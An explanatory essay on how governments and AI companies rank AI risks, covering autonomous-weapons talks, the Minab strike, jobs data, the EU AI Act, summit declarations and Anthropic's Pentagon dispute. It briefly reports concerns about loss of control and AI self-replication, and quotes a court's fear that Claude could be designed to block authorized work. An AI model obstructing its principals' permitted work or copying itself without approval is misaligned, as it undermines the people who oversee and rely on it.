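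*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft said only that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, considers the outcome a failure. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

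The opponents of binding rules included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Estimates of the number in favor vary because people count different things:

- 98 states backed a binding instrument by the middle of the conference, by the campaign's count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
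- 130 countries worldwide support one, by the campaign's broader count, and more than 70 say they are ready to negotiate.
- 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October, but a vote for a resolution doesn't commit a country to a treaty.

By any of these counts, a large majority of states wants rules, but several of the states most likely to build the weapons do not. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as the countries that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that never sign, but it is fragile. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

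The American case against a treaty on autonomous weapons is partly legal and partly humanitarian. A working paper quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons, that non-binding rules would be quicker to update, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. An American statement, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), gives the examples of munitions that deactivate themselves, more precise identification of targets, and less need to fire immediately in self-defense. The last is plausible because a machine with nobody aboard can hold fire until a threat is confirmed.

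This argument refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon must be less lawful than a frightened soldier. It is a weaker argument against new rules, since a treaty could permit precise uses and forbid unpredictable ones, much as the ICRC proposes. Greater precision also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. A precise weapon can still hit the wrong building if the target is misidentified. And if a system halves the rate of mistakes but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistakes rises by half.

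### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours.

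The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so accounts of the causes come from officials who spoke to reporters. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had entered it in the main targeting database. Officials also blamed rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

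The software's share of the blame is in dispute. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press coverage, says some staff at the command running the operation had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, each side assumed the other was checking for outdated or flawed information.

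The Minab strike was probably not an autonomous weapons attack, so a ban on weapons that attack without further human action would not have covered it. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Campaigners can fairly answer that human control means little when staff have only moments to review each target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the pace of strikes makes meaningful control increasingly difficult.

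Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Militaries have also made such errors without AI, as in 1988, when an overwhelmed American warship crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. So someone who puts military AI first because of Minab should want more than a treaty on autonomous weapons. Up-to-date lists of schools and hospitals, published investigations and time to review targets would address the reported causes more directly than a treaty would, and none requires Russia's consent.

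### Jobs

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, set out a "workers first" agenda on AI in October 2025. It wants stronger bargaining rights, a say for workers in how employers introduce AI, limits on monitoring, human review of decisions such as firing, and training for people whose work changes. Unions have already won some of this in contracts. After a long strike in 2023, Hollywood writers gained the right to refuse to use AI, and studios must now disclose when material they give writers is AI-generated.

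Some of these demands don't depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. A warehouse worker dismissed by an algorithm has a complaint even if employment is rising. But the argument for putting jobs ahead of other AI problems depends on how many jobs AI eliminates, and economists disagree about that.

The clearest signs of job losses are among young workers. Using records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline remained when they compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for technology companies can't easily explain it. It occurred mainly in occupations where AI replaces tasks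 rather than assists people.

Studies of whole labor markets have found much less. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. It ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during the spread of the internet.

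These findings can all be right. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of one percent, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide. The fall would still matter a great deal to people trying to start a career. All three studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved considerably since.

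Forecasts differ even more than measurements. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, which comes to under 5% of all work (0.20 × 0.23). He took the 23% from a study of computer vision, so the result depends on whether systems that write and program will spread at the same pace. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) asked what would happen if machines eventually learned to do every task. In their model, wages can rise for a time and then collapse, because machines end up doing all work more cheaply than people. Much of the disagreement is less about economics than about what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt it.

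Economists who would wait for clearer data worry about protecting the wrong jobs. Retraining programs have a mixed record, and a rule that makes automation expensive could slow the growth that pays for help for displaced workers. If the losses are gradual, most people can adjust by changing jobs or retiring.

Unions want rules now because their bargaining power depends on employers still needing their members. A union can negotiate over a chatbot before a call center closes, but has little to bargain with afterwards. Good data can also take years to arrive. *The China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, is the best-known study of how Chinese imports damaged American factory towns, and it came out in 2013, twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization. The country as a whole had coped far better than those towns, many of which had still not recovered years later.

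Some of the union agenda is therefore worth adopting under either forecast. Advance notice of AI-related layoffs and human review of dismissals would cost little if job losses stay small, and the notices would give the cautious economists the data they want. Measures that would cost a lot if the pessimists are wrong, such as a tax on automation or a ban on replacing whole categories of workers, need better evidence. Polls in which Americans put protecting workers near the top of their priorities don't distinguish between these two kinds of measures.

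## What have governments and AI companies put first?

Laws, budgets and lost contracts are better evidence of what governments and companies put first than their statements are, because they show what each will give up. By that standard, the American government has put competition with China first, and the European Union has put individual rights and product safety first. China's binding rules deal mainly with the content chatbots produce. The leading AI companies have written rules for themselves about catastrophic risk while racing to build better models.

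### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about AI safety (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They also mentioned bias and privacy, but the joint work they promised was mainly on frontier risks. Later summits emphasized other issues.

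| Summit | Main emphasis of the declaration | Major powers that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Research on the risks of frontier AI | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open and inclusive AI, work, the environment | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, economic growth, adoption | None |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the text in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the text had too little on national security and global governance. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

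The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. Endorsing it committed them to little, since its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes. The financial commitments were for infrastructure instead, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced more than $250 billion of them, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

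Hosts largely set the agenda of these meetings, so the change doesn't prove that governments stopped worrying about catastrophe. The firmest promise on catastrophic risk came from sixteen companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would publish. The companies set these limits themselves, and no government can enforce them.

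### The United States and the race with China

Many American officials think the greatest danger from AI is that China will lead in it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, argued in 2021 that the leading country would gain better weapons, better intelligence and faster growth, and would influence how everyone else uses the technology. China already used AI to monitor and repress its own people, so by this argument, losing the race would also make surveillance and military AI worse. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defense AI research to double each year, reaching $32 billion by 2026, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

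President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", called for faster construction of data centers and fewer regulations. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The plan kept testing of frontier models for weapons and cyber risks as a matter of national security. Groups worried about extinction had begun to make their case in similar terms. In its submission on the plan, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recommended mandatory off-switches as a way of "protecting the presidency from loss of control".

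Federal policy on frontier models still relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In September, six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Two weeks earlier, he had responded to AI executives who wanted to slow down by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

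Trump has not always put beating China first. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are much faster than those it could sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The sales reduce America's lead in computing power, one of its main advantages over China, though supporters say they keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology.

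The standard objection to racing is that it weakens safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examine this objection with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team can skip precautions to go faster, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. If the leading team knows how far ahead it is, it takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

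The objection to slowing down is that a country that does so alone gives up its lead. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, put that lead at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait would be shorter than that lead, but if every generation of models needed a 90-day wait and China never waited, two or three waits would use it up. Amodei therefore also wants coordination with China and strict controls on chip exports. Whether this would work depends on facts that neither side of the debate can yet establish, such as how far ahead American companies are and whether China would reciprocate.

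### The European Union's legal ranking

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to an official ranking of priorities than any declaration, because it sets duties and fines for categories of AI. The fines below are maximums, given as shares of a company's worldwide annual sales. For large companies, the maximum is a fixed sum if that is higher.

| Category | Example | Main duty | Start | Fine |
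|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Police scanning a crowd's faces live | Don't do it, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 | 7% |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Check the data, keep records, have human oversight | December 2027 | 3% |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that it is AI | August 2026 | 3% |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None | None | None |
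| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A frontier model such as Claude | Test for severe risks, reduce them, report serious incidents | August 2025 | 3% |

Similar uses of facial recognition can fall into different categories. Police may scan a crowd live only in a few situations, such as a search for a kidnapped child. If they run a still image through a database afterwards, as Detroit police did before arresting Robert Williams, the law classes the system as high-risk and allows it under conditions.

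The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under an official code of practice, developers should assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that underestimates a new risk may have made an honest mistake, whereas a company that sells a banned product has broken a clear rule. The lower fine for developers therefore doesn't mean that Europe considers these dangers less serious than face scanning.

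The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for hiring software and similar uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Its supporters argued that companies still lacked the technical standards needed to comply. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from December 2026. Because of the postponement, the duties on frontier developers began more than two years before those meant to protect job applicants from biased software. The existential-risk camp has therefore done better in Europe than the AI ethics camp, at least on timing.

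The EU AI Act does not rank autonomous weapons because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave power over national security with the member states.

### China's plans and its binding rules

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American plan. It promotes shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, help for poorer countries and a central role for the United Nations. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. The program would benefit other countries and also give China customers and influence.

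China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk more fully than many Western critics of China assume. It covers loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. But the framework is guidance, and in law China has put political control first. Its binding rules for public chatbots, in force since 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and many of them to pass a security assessment.

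Several senior Chinese scientists take frontier risk as seriously as Hinton and Bengio do. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined both of them in Beijing in 2024 to propose "red lines", such as prohibiting AI from copying or improving itself without human approval and from helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Other Chinese scholars respond that failing to develop AI would be the greatest threat to security, which is close to the American argument for racing.

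These views may leave some room for agreement. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. The US and Chinese governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development.

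### The United Nations and unequal access

For many poorer countries, the first problem is having little access to AI and little say over it. A UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives for its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them. Unequal access is also partly a safety problem, because a country without computing power or trained staff can't easily check the systems it imports.

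The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, but did not recommend an international AI agency. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may examine only non-military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The agenda included human rights, safety and gaps in access, but the meeting could not bind governments.

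The fund shows how far spending lags behind the declarations. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for it, little more than 1% of the infrastructure investment that Vaishnaw announced at the summit in New Delhi. Private investors expect a return on data centers, but few will pay to train officials in countries that can't afford much AI.

### What the companies promise

Each of the largest developers has published a framework that describes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The table lists the main dangers in the 2025 versions and, for each company, a decision or clause that limits its commitment.

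| Company | Dangers tracked | Limit on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | May loosen its rules if a rival releases a dangerous model |
| Google DeepMind | Those weapons and cyber attacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in 2025 |
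| Meta | Cyber attacks; chemical and biological weapons | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which the other three signed |

These frameworks put catastrophic risk well ahead of discrimination and job losses, which the companies mostly leave to usage rules and research programs. The limits arise because each company fears losing ground to less careful rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

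Many of the companies' staff want governments to solve that problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow development.

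Amodei went further in the November essay, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can build better AI, and control over the pace of frontier development as a whole. He rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy: leading the field gives the company more influence over safety but speeds up everyone's development. OpenAI also wants federal oversight, and argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that only the government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise this requires.

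Critics call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks dismissed the alarm as a ploy by the major players. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but says that Anthropic is winning it and shouldn't be trusted to police the industry.

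The charge is plausible for some rules and weak for others. Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown that kept AI companies in their current ranking, and a small firm would struggle to pay for audits that a large one can easily afford. But if the law applied only to the few most capable models, small firms would avoid the cost and Anthropic would be among the first to pay it. Independent regulators, rather than developers, could also set the limits.

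### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said publicly that such weapons might one day prove necessary for defense, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

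The refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its safety framework, because it cost the company a contract worth up to $200 million and put other military business at risk. The refusal was also narrow, since Anthropic supported most military uses of Claude and its surveillance restriction protected only Americans.

Pentagon officials argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do. This argument has some force, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But in Geneva the US government opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons, and Congress has passed no general ban on them. Without such a law, a supplier's contract may be one of the few limits on their use.

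Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal power. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

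On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.
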